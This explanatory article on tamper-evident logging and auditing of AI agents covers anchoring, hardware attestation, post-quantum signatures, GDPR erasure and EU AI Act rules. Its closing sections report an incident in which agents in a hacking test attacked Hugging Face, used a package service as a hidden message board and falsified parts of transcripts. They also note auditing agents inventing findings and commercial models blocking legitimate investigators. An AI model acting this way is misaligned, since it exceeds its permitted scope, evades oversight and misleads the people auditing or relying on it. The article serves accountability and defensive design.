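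| Signed digest, a signed hash of the log | The holder of the signing key | Whose key counts | Sign a new history, if the operator holds the key |
| Timestamp authority, a service that signs a hash with the current time | The authority's clock and key | Which authority | Obtain timestamps for two histories |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or a quorum of witnesses | Which log and which witnesses | Collude with them |
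| Public blockchain | The network's continued operation and the permanence of settled entries | Which account belongs to the recorder | Post from two accounts, or post late |

A signed digest can be good evidence if the signer is not a party to the dispute. Amazon's CloudTrail service, for example, publishes signed digests of its customers' cloud activity, but these don't help in a dispute with Amazon. A timestamp authority can cheaply show that a hash existed by a certain time, but it stamps any hash it receives and doesn't check whether two hashes come from conflicting versions of the same day's log.

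Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain mainly for parties who never agreed on an intermediary. They think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamp authority or transparency log may be better for companies that work together regularly. This seems right for the battery company and its supplier, whose contract could name both an authority and a witness. The blockchain's advantage is greatest for a customer whose house burned down, because the customer never signed that contract and might reasonably distrust an authority the two companies had chosen.

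### What the Flight Recorder's tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder in five versions, each adding one layer to the one before. They created a log of 10,000 entries and attacked it at ten positions, including the last two entries.

| Attack | No hashes | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
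| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equivocation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The checker raised no false alarms. The chain caught nine attacks out of ten (90%) and missed the one on the final entry. The tree caught that attack too, because the recorder had already computed a root that covered that entry.

That result partly reflects the size of the test. The log had 10,000 entries and each epoch had 100, so the final entry completed an epoch. If the log had stopped at 10,050 entries, the last 50 would have been in an open epoch with no root. The attacks were also fairly naive, except for equivocation. A hash chain reveals an edit in the middle only if the attacker doesn't recompute the later hashes, and an operator would recompute them. To test equivocation, the researchers used a separate recorder to build a second, internally valid branch,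 which they could detect only by comparing its epoch roots with the anchored ones.

The abstract of the paper says that the full system "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. According to the paper's own measurements, these are totals:

| Version | Median time per entry | Size per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured record | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes |
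| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes |
| With anchors | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes |

Compared with a plain log, the full system adds 27.3 microseconds and 240 bytes. The time is a median, so it doesn't reflect the extra time needed to close an epoch, which happens once every hundred entries. Building the tree and signing the anchor raised the 99th percentile to about 30 milliseconds. Both times are small compared with a call to a language model, which usually takes seconds.

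Between two anchors, an intruder can rewrite recent entries without contradicting any deposit. Anchoring more often shortens this period of exposure, but each anchor takes time and costs money. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation required for an anchor on a test network, then estimated the price of anchoring 100,000 entries on the main Ethereum blockchain and on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions in bulk and settles them on the main chain.

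| Entries per anchor | Exposure, at one entry per second | Main chain | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The prices depend on assumed transaction fees and an Ether price of $2,500. Many layer-2 networks rely on a single computer to order transactions. If that computer fails, the period of exposure grows until the recorder can post again, possibly through the main chain.

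Anchoring after a fixed number of entries works poorly for a log that receives few entries. The battery team recorded only 47 of its required events in the eleven days from 2 March, so an epoch of 100 entries could have stayed open for weeks. The team would do better to anchor every hour, however few entries there are. At the prices above, a year of hourly anchors would cost about $20 on layer 2 and $60,000 on the main chain.

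A fixed schedule also makes delay visible. An operator who can choose when to anchor can wait to see whether the day's records are embarrassing before anchoring them. For the schedule to work, someone outside the company has to expect each anchor and ask about any that are late.

### Hardware attestation

Anchors show that a log hasn't changed since its deposit, but not which program wrote it. An administrator could have replaced the recorder on 1 March with a version that skips certain entries. Hardware attestation addresses this by having a computer chip sign a statement about the software it has loaded.

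1. The recorder starts inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine whose memory the chip protects from the operating system and its administrators.
2. The chip computes a hash of the loaded software, known as the *measurement*, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. An outside verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published hash of the approved recorder.

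If the signing key for the log exists only inside this environment, an administrator can't sign a rewritten history without breaking the chip's protection or finding a flaw in the approved program. The checker then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company's staff.

*TRACE v0.1* (Trust Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for recording such evidence about AI agents. It is unrelated to the memory method called TRACE. OPAQUE, a security company, developed the specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation (2026) took over its governance in August. The June version is a developer preview and may still change. Its main fields would record the following about D's approval.

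| Field | Contents | Use in the battery case |
|---|---|---|
| `runtime` | Type of chip and measurement | Shows which recorder program the chip loaded |
| `build_provenance` | How someone built the program | Connects the measurement to published source code |
| `policy` | Hash and version of the rules, and whether the system enforced them | Shows which approval rules applied on 5 March |
| `model` | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | Identifies the model behind D |
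| `tool_transcript` | Hash of the tool calls and their number | Exposes a transcript with a call missing or altered |
| `appraisal` | The verifier's verdict | Saves the reader from repeating the check |
| `transparency` | Link to an entry in a public registry | Anchors the record |

One signature covers all of these, so nobody can attach a valid measurement from one run to the policy of another. This binding is TRACE's main contribution, since the parts come from existing standards. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one of those standards defines the three roles TRACE uses: an attester produces the evidence, a verifier assesses it and a relying party acts on the result. For D's approval, these could be the company's server, an independent verification service and the regulator. A regulator who reads only the verdict trusts the verification service as well as the chip.

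Some fields have stronger evidence behind them than others. A chip can measure software that it runs, but if D's model runs on a provider's servers, the company's chip can't measure the weights. The hash in the `model` field would then need separate evidence from the provider.

Mboizi (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that the project acknowledges other limits. TRACE doesn't protect the hardware against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing or power use. It also can't prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. For example, D's approval could have a flawless TRACE record and still rest on one report counted three times.

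A check at launch also can't detect a later attack. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, checking software at launch is now a foundation of this kind of computing, while continuous checking at runtime "remains largely undefined". If an attacker exploits a flaw in the recorder on 8 March, the measurement from its launch on 1 March will still be correct. Attestation makes a takeover harder, but Schneier and Kelsey's limit still applies to attested machines, so entries written after a takeover can't be trusted.

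### Signatures that must last for years

The customer's lawsuit might not reach a court until 2036, but a signature made in March 2026 is good evidence only while its algorithm remains secure. Once someone can work out private keys from public ones, a forger can sign any text and date it 5 March 2026, and a checker can't tell the forgery from the original.

The standard defence is to renew the evidence before the old algorithm fails. Suppose the company obtained a timestamp T₁ in 2026 with an older algorithm. In 2027 it obtains another one with a newer algorithm, covering the record, its signature and the old timestamp:

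T₂ = Sign_new(H_new(record ‖ signature ‖ T₁), 2027).

T₂ shows that the signature and T₁ already existed in 2027. If the older algorithm was still sound in 2027, a reader in 2036 can rely on both, even if anybody can forge them by then. The company repeats the step whenever T₂'s algorithm begins to look weak. It must do this before the algorithm is broken, because a timestamp made afterward could cover a forgery.

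Renewal takes little work if only the signature algorithm is at risk, because the company can timestamp the latest root, which covers every entry in the tree. It takes more work if the hash function is weakening. A new timestamp on an old root would still depend on the weak function, so the company needs to have kept all the original entries and must hash them again with a stronger one.

Planning for renewal, which used to look like a task for the 2030s, has become more urgent since OpenAI and Anthropic announced cryptographic weaknesses on 5 December 2026. The companies did not name the algorithms at risk, but they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times'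 *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

Nobody outside a small group can therefore say whether the signature on D's approval uses an affected algorithm. The algorithm may well be due for replacement anyway. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* contains a key for P-256, an elliptic curve that a large quantum computer could break, although the Technology Innovation Institute is contributing post-quantum protection to the project. The Flight Recorder signs its anchoring transactions with ECDSA, which such a computer could also break. A forger who obtained the recorder's key could post new anchors under its name, but the rule that the earliest anchor counts would protect epochs that already have one.

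The hash functions are probably safer, because one of NIST's two post-quantum signature standards, which the findings don't affect, is built from hash functions, with SHA-256 among the options. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the scheme's designers avoided relying on collision resistance, the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. A log does rely on it, since an operator who could prepare two versions of an entry with the same hash could later swap one for the other without changing the tree.

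The companion transparency-log specifications *tlog witness* and *tlog checkpoint* already recommend ML-DSA-44, a version of NIST's other post-quantum signature standard. Its signatures take 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. Signing every entry would add a lot of data, but a recorder that signs one root per 100 entries adds only about 24 bytes per entry.

Post-quantum signature schemes aren't guaranteed to stay secure for long either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The result affected no production system, but a company that had adopted HAWK early for a ten-year archive would have had to start again with another scheme.

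A log therefore has to be able to change algorithms without losing its history. Each signature and hash should come with the name of its algorithm, and the checker needs a dated list of acceptable ones. Without that list, a forger could name a broken algorithm and use it. Certificate Transparency 2.0 keeps such lists in public registries, partly for this reason. For records that matter as much as D's approval, the company can also sign each root twice, with algorithms based on different mathematics, and tell checkers to require both signatures, so that a forger would have to break both algorithms.

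## Keeping, disclosing and deleting records

A log that exposes every deletion also makes lawful deletion difficult. Suppose R names the technician who ran the heat test and gives a phone number. The team has stored a copy of R, and in September the technician asks the battery company to erase these details.

### Append-only logs and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and requires it to delete the data once that purpose ends. People can also ask for erasure earlier. The GDPR makes exceptions, such as for legal claims, so the company could probably keep the test results in case a cell catches fire, but it would find keeping the phone number harder to justify.

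If the phone number is in the hash chain itself, removing it will look like tampering. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the GDPR. It warns that a company that did not design its chain to allow deletion may have to delete the whole chain. The guidelines mainly concern ledgers that several parties share, but the GDPR also applies to a log that one company keeps for itself.

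Correcting personal data can be easier. The EDPB accepts that in some cases it is enough to add a later entry that cancels the earlier one, which is how the team already corrects its beliefs.

### Separating payloads from the log

The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues divide each event into a payload and a record. The payload holds the full content, including what the agent proposed, what ran and what came back. The record holds an identifier, a sequence number, the hash of the payload, the hash of the previous record and a few readable details, such as the tool's name and the time. The recorder encrypts the payload and stores it separately. Because the chain, the tree and the anchors cover only the records, the company can delete a payload without affecting them.

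Each payload has its own key, which the recorder derives in two steps:

Kₜ = HKDF(master, epoch_idₜ)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event_idᵢ)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys from a secret. It derives a key Kₜ for each epoch from the master secret, then a key kₜ,ᵢ for each event from the epoch key. The same inputs always give the same key, but someone who has one event's key can't use it to find the epoch key or any other event's key.

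### Opening three events out of a thousand

Suppose the log has 1,000 events in ten epochs, and a regulator wants to read about A's fetch of R, the fetch of the corrected report, and D's approval.

1. The regulator picks the three events from the records, using the times and tool names.
2. For each event, the company sends the record, the encrypted payload, its key and a Merkle proof.
3. The regulator decrypts the payload, hashes it and compares the result with the payload hash in the record.
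4. The regulator hashes the record, follows the proof up to the epoch root and compares that root with the anchor.

The three keys take 96 bytes, at 32 bytes each, and the other 997 payloads stay unreadable. The regulator should choose the events, because the company could otherwise pick only those that reflect well on it. The last step also works without a key, so the company can prove that a record is genuine without revealing its payload.

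This protection depends on the company handing over only the event keys. If a court orders it to produce the epoch keys instead, and the three events fall in three different epochs, the recipient can open 300 payloads. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme gives selective disclosure only when the audit is cooperative. For future work, they suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that an event complied with a policy without revealing the payload to anyone.

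### Deleting a payload by destroying its key

Destroying every copy of the key makes an encrypted payload unreadable. This is usually easier than deleting every copy of the payload, because payloads tend to end up in many backups, while a well-run system keeps its keys in only a few places.

With derived keys, however, deleting an event's key achieves nothing by itself, because anyone with the epoch key can recompute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the company to destroy the epoch key or "re-wrap" the key material. Under their formula, anyone with the master secret can also recompute the epoch key, so the company must destroy that secret too. To erase one payload out of 1,000, the company could first save the other nine epoch keys and the 99 remaining event keys from the affected epoch under a new secret. These 108 keys take up about 3.5 kilobytes. It could then destroy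 the old master secret, the affected epoch key and the event's key.

A simpler design gives each event an independent random key and stores the keys in a table. The company can then erase a payload by deleting one row, and a million keys need only 32 megabytes. But the table is harder to guard than a single master secret, and the company has to back it up and remove each deleted key from every backup.

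The technician's request covers only a few lines of R, and the company still needs the rest. The company can make a redacted copy, log the copy's hash with a note of what it removed, and then destroy the key to the original. The redacted copy won't match the original hash or any signature by the laboratory, so later readers would have to trust the company that it removed only a name and a number. The supplier could help by comparing the two copies before the company destroys the key and signing a statement that the test results are the same.

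Destroying a key also leaves readable copies elsewhere intact. The technician's name may still appear in A's note or in the database that investigators search. The query for R's descendants lists the places to check.

The log should record each deletion, with the event's identifier, the date, the reason and the person who approved it. Otherwise an investigator can't tell a deletion made for privacy from a cover-up. A company that wanted to hide the correction of 10 March could still invent a privacy request, so the same person should not be able to both approve a deletion and carry it out.

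### Hashes of guessable data

The payload's hash stays in the log after the payload is deleted, and it can reveal what the payload contained. Suppose a payload contains only the word "approved" and the staff number of the manager who signed off. If the company has 400 employees, anyone with a staff list can hash all 400 possibilities in less than a second and see which one matches. Encrypting the payload doesn't prevent this, because the hash comes from the unencrypted text.

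The remedy is to add a salt, a long random value, before hashing:

h = H(salt ‖ payload).

Anyone trying to guess the data would now have to guess the salt too, which is infeasible if the salt is 32 random bytes. The EDPB also accepts a keyed hash, which uses a secret key for the same purpose, and considers plain hashes generally insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain. After the company deletes the salt or key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data if neither has leaked and the algorithm remains secure.

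The Flight Recorder could get the same effect by including a random field in every payload. The hash of R should then have no salt of its own, so that authorized programs can still match it across events, and it should stay inside the encrypted payloads. If the hash were in the readable part of the record, anyone with a copy of R could confirm that the team had read it.

The EDPB also describes cryptographic commitments, which are values that fix a piece of data without revealing it. With a "perfectly hiding" commitment, what remains after deletion is useless to an attacker with any amount of computing power. But such a scheme relies on a mathematical assumption to stop the company from later passing off a different payload as the original. A large quantum computer could break the assumption behind some common versions, which is a serious drawback for evidence that has to last ten years.

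### Whether key destruction counts as erasure

Destroying the encryption key may count as deleting personal data, but there is no general rule. The EDPB considers both encrypted personal data and its hash to be personal data. Destroying the key makes the data unintelligible only until someone breaks the encryption, which will eventually happen if the data stays available indefinitely. The company should therefore also delete the encrypted payload wherever it can.

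The EDPB allows for a chain that keeps some data after an erasure request if the company makes that data effectively anonymous. This means that nobody should be able to identify the person from what remains by any means reasonably likely to be used. Once the payload, key and salt are deleted, a record that a gateway fetched a document at 09:14 on 2 March probably doesn't identify the technician. But a record of a manager's approval might still identify the manager, because colleagues know who was on duty. Using random identifiers in the records and storing the list of names elsewhere would reduce this risk.

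In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejected requests to recognize particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise do not claim that their erasure method satisfies the GDPR. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata identifies someone.

The EDPB wants organizations to use a public blockchain only if public access is necessary for the purpose, and otherwise to prefer a ledger with controlled access or a different technology. It also advises against putting personal data on a blockchain, even encrypted or hashed, although elsewhere it accepts a keyed hash when a company needs proof on the chain. An epoch root is safer to publish than the hash of one person's data because it combines 100 records. The battery company and its supplier could avoid most of this problem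 by agreeing on a timestamp authority as the anchor instead.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act can require companies to keep logs that they might otherwise delete. Its logging rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that score credit applications or filter job applicants, and certain AI safety components in products. A company that uses agents to choose a battery supplier probably isn't covered by these rules, but it would probably have to comply if its agents also screened job applicants.

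The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Explain to deployers how to collect and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
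| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring how deployers operate it. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

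Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act also leaves the GDPR in force, so a company can't use the Act to justify keeping every prompt indefinitely.

For most systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, as the appliedAI Institute points out. Article 12 doesn't mention prompts or model reasoning, or name any hash, signature or other cryptographic method. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, by a developer of a log-signing tool, argues that any well-designed chain of signed receipts will satisfy the aim of Article 12. This claim is too strong, because a signed log could still omit the events that Article 12 covers.

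### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The logging duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Older guides still give the original date of 2 August 2026, which was postponed by an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. Since the regulation changed many parts of the Act, anyone drafting a policy should check the current wording. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes.

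Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Two drafts cover logging: prEN 18229-1, a European draft that also covers human oversight, and ISO/IEC DIS 24970, an international one. Help Net Security reported in spring 2026 that neither was complete. Once the EU has published the reference of a harmonized European standard, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An international standard doesn't provide this presumption unless the EU adopts it for that purpose. Until a logging standard provides the presumption, a company should keep a written explanation of how its log serves the three purposes in Article 12.

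The amending regulation also lets the Commission's AI Office order an operator to retain all data and documents necessary to assess compliance. This power covers the systems the Office supervises, which include many where one company developed both the model and the system. A deletion program therefore needs a way to suspend scheduled deletions when such an order or a lawsuit arrives.

### How long to keep each record

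Brömme notes that recording more makes it easier to reconstruct events but adds privacy and deletion duties, and wants companies to settle this trade-off in an explicit policy. The EDPB similarly expects a retention period for each kind of data, according to its purpose, and doesn't accept the lifetime of a blockchain as the default. A policy for the battery team might look like this:

| Material | Period | Reason |
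|---|---|---|
| Signals that no decision used | 30 days | A later decision may still draw on them |
| D's reasoning | One year, or longer in a dispute | It helps to explain the decision but may repeat personal details |
| R, the messages, D's belief and the approval | Ten years after the last sale of a product with these cells | A customer may bring a claim after a fire |
| Records, proofs and roots | As long as any payload that depends on them | Nobody could check the payload without them |

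The ten-year retention period reflects the usual time limit on product liability claims in the EU. The AI Act's six months would be far too short for a battery that may stay in use for a decade.

If D's model runs on an outside provider's servers, the provider may keep its own copies of prompts and outputs for a period set by its contract and policies. The battery company can't erase those copies by destroying its own keys, and the provider may delete them before an investigator asks for them. The team should save what it needs when it calls the model, and find out how long the provider keeps the rest.

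Read access needs similar care, since a complete record of the team's work would be valuable to a competitor. Most staff need only the records, not the payloads. Anyone who wants to read a payload should give a reason and get approval for that event's key, and the system should log the request.

### Storage costs

At the Flight Recorder's 512 bytes per event, a large company whose agents take a million actions a day would produce 512 megabytes daily, or about 187 gigabytes a year. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing a year's data would cost less than $4 a month.

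The text that agents read takes far more space. If the input to each action averages 200 kilobytes, a year's inputs come to 73 terabytes and cost about $1,460 a month to store. If the company instead kept everything for 30 days and then only the 5% that contributed to important decisions, it would have about 10 terabytes after a year, at roughly $190 a month.

The recorder can save more space by storing each document once, however many agents read it. This doesn't work if the recorder encrypts the document separately for each event, because the encrypted copies all differ. Giving each document its own key avoids this, but destroying that key makes the document unreadable for every event that used it.

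### Keeping old records usable

To check D's approval in 2036, a reader will need the payload, its key, the record, the Merkle proof and the anchor. They will also need the schema that explains the fields, the serialization rules, the names of the algorithms, software that can run the checks, and evidence of which anchoring account belonged to the company. A public blockchain supplies only the anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the parties must arrange separately to keep the other material available, and that if the only copy of a payload is lost, it can't be recovered from the anchor.

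It makes sense to archive these things together, with the keys stored separately under stricter access. The software should come with its source code and a written specification, so that somebody can write a replacement if the software no longer runs. A sample record with its correct hash would let that person test the replacement. If a file format becomes obsolete, the team should add a converted copy but keep the original, because conversion changes the hash.

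According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A yearly exercise would provide this proof. Someone who did not build the system should pick an old event at random, then try to open and verify it on a clean computer using only the archive and that event's key.

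## Auditing a record and judging what it proves

Suppose a battery catches fire in 2028 and the customer's insurer hires an auditor. The battery company says D approved the supplier because three independent sources reported that the cells pass, but this is wrong because all three reports came from R. The company also hands over an archive in which every hash matches. An auditor who checked only the hashes could truthfully report that nobody had altered the archive, and the insurer might easily think this confirmed the company's explanation.

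### The procedure

1. Fix the claim. The company's explanation contains at least four: that D approved the supplier on 5 March, that D had received three favourable messages by then, that the messages were independent, and that the cells passed. The auditor should write these down before opening the archive, because it is easy to drift towards whatever question the log happens to answer.
2. Obtain keys and anchors independently. The recorder's public key can come from a certificate authority or the supply contract, and the anchored root from an outside witness or the supplier. Neither should come from the archive, which the company could have rewritten.
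3. Verify integrity. The auditor recomputes the hashes and checks the proofs and signatures. The date of the anchor also matters because, as Brömme notes, an anchor fixes the latest time at which a record can have come into existence, not the time of the event. If the witness received the root at noon on 5 March, the company can't have written the approval after learning of the correction. If the witness first received it on 13 March, the company could have.
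4. Measure coverage. The team's log has 47 of the 50 required events, and the missing three are reads from shared memory. The auditor looks them up in the memory database and finds that one was C opening A's note. The company also runs that database, so this is weaker evidence than an outside record would be.
5. Trace support. The auditor follows the links back from the three messages and reads the texts to check that the links are right. All three messages lead to R, so the claim of independence fails.
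6. Check the sources against the world. The auditor asks the laboratory for its own copy of R and its test notes, and learns why it corrected the report. If the laboratory had never noticed its mistake, the auditor might have discovered it only by having the cells tested again.
7. State the conclusion with its limits.

For the insurer, the conclusion might read:

> D approved the supplier by noon on 5 March 2026, after receiving three favourable messages. All three were based on one laboratory report, which the laboratory corrected on 10 March. The company's log lacked three required events, which the auditor found in another company database. The records do not establish why the model behind D approved the supplier.

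The last sentence is there because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

An audit can continue after one step fails. If the approval's hash did not match, the auditor could compare the supplier's copy of the approval with the company's and try to find out which had changed.

### Brömme's evidence claims

Brömme proposes writing each conclusion as an *evidence claim* with six parts. The event is what the claim is about, and the property is what the evidence is meant to establish about it. The mechanism is the technical or organizational means of establishing it. The assumptions must hold for the mechanism to work, the limitation states what remains unproven, and the threat scope names the kind of error or attack that the claim addresses. The battery case needs more than one claim:

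| Part | The approval | Its grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Event | D's approval on 5 March | The three messages to D |
| Property | The company's system recorded this approval, and nobody has changed the record since | All three messages derive from R |
| Mechanism | The recorder's signature, a Merkle proof and the witness's copy of the root | Matching hashes and Derive links, checked against the texts |
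| Assumptions | The key was secret, the recorder worked properly and the witness is honest | The recorder captured what the advisers read, and the auditor judged the derivations correctly |
| Limitation | Doesn't show that D had the authority to approve or that the decision was wise | Doesn't rule out further sources that nobody recorded |
| Threat scope | Someone later denies or alters the approval | Someone mistakes copies for independent reports |

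Brömme distinguishes a recorded approval from an authorized one. To show that an approval was authorized, the auditor also needs evidence of D's role and the policy that applied. In the battery case this evidence is weak, because the purchasing manager's request did not cover an approval. Brömme also wants every audit finding to include the policy version, so that the auditor judges D by the rules in force on 5 March.

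The model is conceptual, and Brömme has not tested it on a working system. The model also has no rules yet for combining claims, resolving conflicts between them or expressing degrees of confidence. The lack of rules matters in the battery case because both claims depend on the same recorder. If an intruder had controlled the recorder on 5 March, both claims could fail, so the auditor shouldn't treat one as independent confirmation of the other.

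### From "unaltered" to "true"

Much of the confusion about audits comes from assuming that one finding implies another. In each row below, the auditor can establish the finding in the left column, but the one in the middle column does not hold.

| Holds | Fails | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Signed by this key | An administrator inserts an approval just before the noon anchor. Nobody has changed the entry since, but the recorder's key never signed it. |
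| Signed by this key | Complete | The recorder signed all 47 of its records, but three required reads are missing. |
| Complete | Supported | The log contains all 50 events, and they reveal one laboratory test behind the claim of three. |
| Supported | True | R gives good reason to think that the cells pass, but the laboratory made a mistake. |

A claim can also be true even if an earlier check fails, since a hash mismatch may come from a harmless edit, such as a corrected spelling mistake. The auditor should report the mismatch and look for the reason before drawing conclusions about the contents.

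### The records of the Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability. Several parties held records of what happened, but none had the full history.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company used language-model agents to analyze more than 17,000 logged events. The agents reconstructed the incident's timeline in hours, while Hugging Face would have expected the work to take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An organization that plans to use a model for audits should check in advance that the model will do the work.

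A later and more detailed timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used and matched them with the logs of its own platform. The match makes the history more credible, because a false entry in one set of logs would probably have no counterpart in the other. But the count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and nobody had an outside list of how many there should have been, so the share of actions recovered can't be calculated. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, so the count is also a poor measure of harm.

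On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the intrusion. The answer came from comparing its records with OpenAI's. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

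OpenAI already had records of similar behaviour. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to agents using a software-package service as a message board during the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop, and the incident-response leaders did not learn how significant the messages were. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The responders had the evidence but did not pass it on effectively, so a better archive would not have helped with this.

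### Six days with OpenAI's records

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the outside investigation. Two of the investigators work at METR and one at Redwood Research, another research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. The investigation did not cover the security of OpenAI's systems or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

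OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues state that no redaction affected their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also disclose that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions, and the disclosure helps readers weigh them.

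OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test this set, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from a copy of the board and searched the set for the action that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for another six, and concluded that the set contained a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

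This is a good way to estimate coverage when no list of expected events exists, because the sample comes from a different source than the transcripts. With only 100 messages, though, the share traceable to an exact action could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97% in the full set. The test also can't detect an action that left no message on the board.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When they tested the method on known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error of that size could reverse the apparent order of two events and make it seem that an agent had acted on a message before anyone wrote it.

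The integrity of the records was also in doubt. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to change or delete messages but saw none succeed, and they consider significant alteration unlikely. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale in the cases they saw.

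### Gaps that outside records could have closed

If a recorder beyond the agents' reach had received every action as it happened, the investigators would not have needed to estimate the times. The recorder would also have kept the activity that some transcripts lost when an agent's environment was reset. If a list of all the runs had been deposited with a third party each day, the investigators could have learned on the first visit how many transcripts were missing. Hourly anchors of the message board could have shown whether anyone changed old messages before OpenAI made its copy.

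Better identification of agents would also have helped. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package service, so a log of the credential's use could not by itself show which agent was responsible. OpenAI has since removed the shared credential from new workloads and plans a common baseline of monitoring for its research systems.

Anchors would have helped much less with the falsified transcripts, because those entries were already false when the system recorded them. A second recorder at a different capture point might expose a mismatch, as long as the agents can't tamper with both. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also communicated outside the main board, though probably not much. Neither anchors nor a second recorder would necessarily have caught that communication.

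Even perfect storage would have left some questions open. OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it, so the investigators could not run it again to test whether a particular message had changed an agent's behaviour. Complete records also would not have widened the scope of the investigation or removed OpenAI's right to redact the report.

### Who audits an auditing agent

The investigators had time to read only a small part of the material themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review. One analysis, for example, did not make clear that the behaviour it described was deceptive.

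GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Brömme treats an auditing agent's finding as another claim that needs evidence of its own. The minimum safeguards are:

- signing keys that someone other than the operator of the evidence system controls
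- a fixed version of the policy that the agent applied
- hashes of the records it received and the findings it produced
- a record of its model and prompt
- a separate route for capturing its activity
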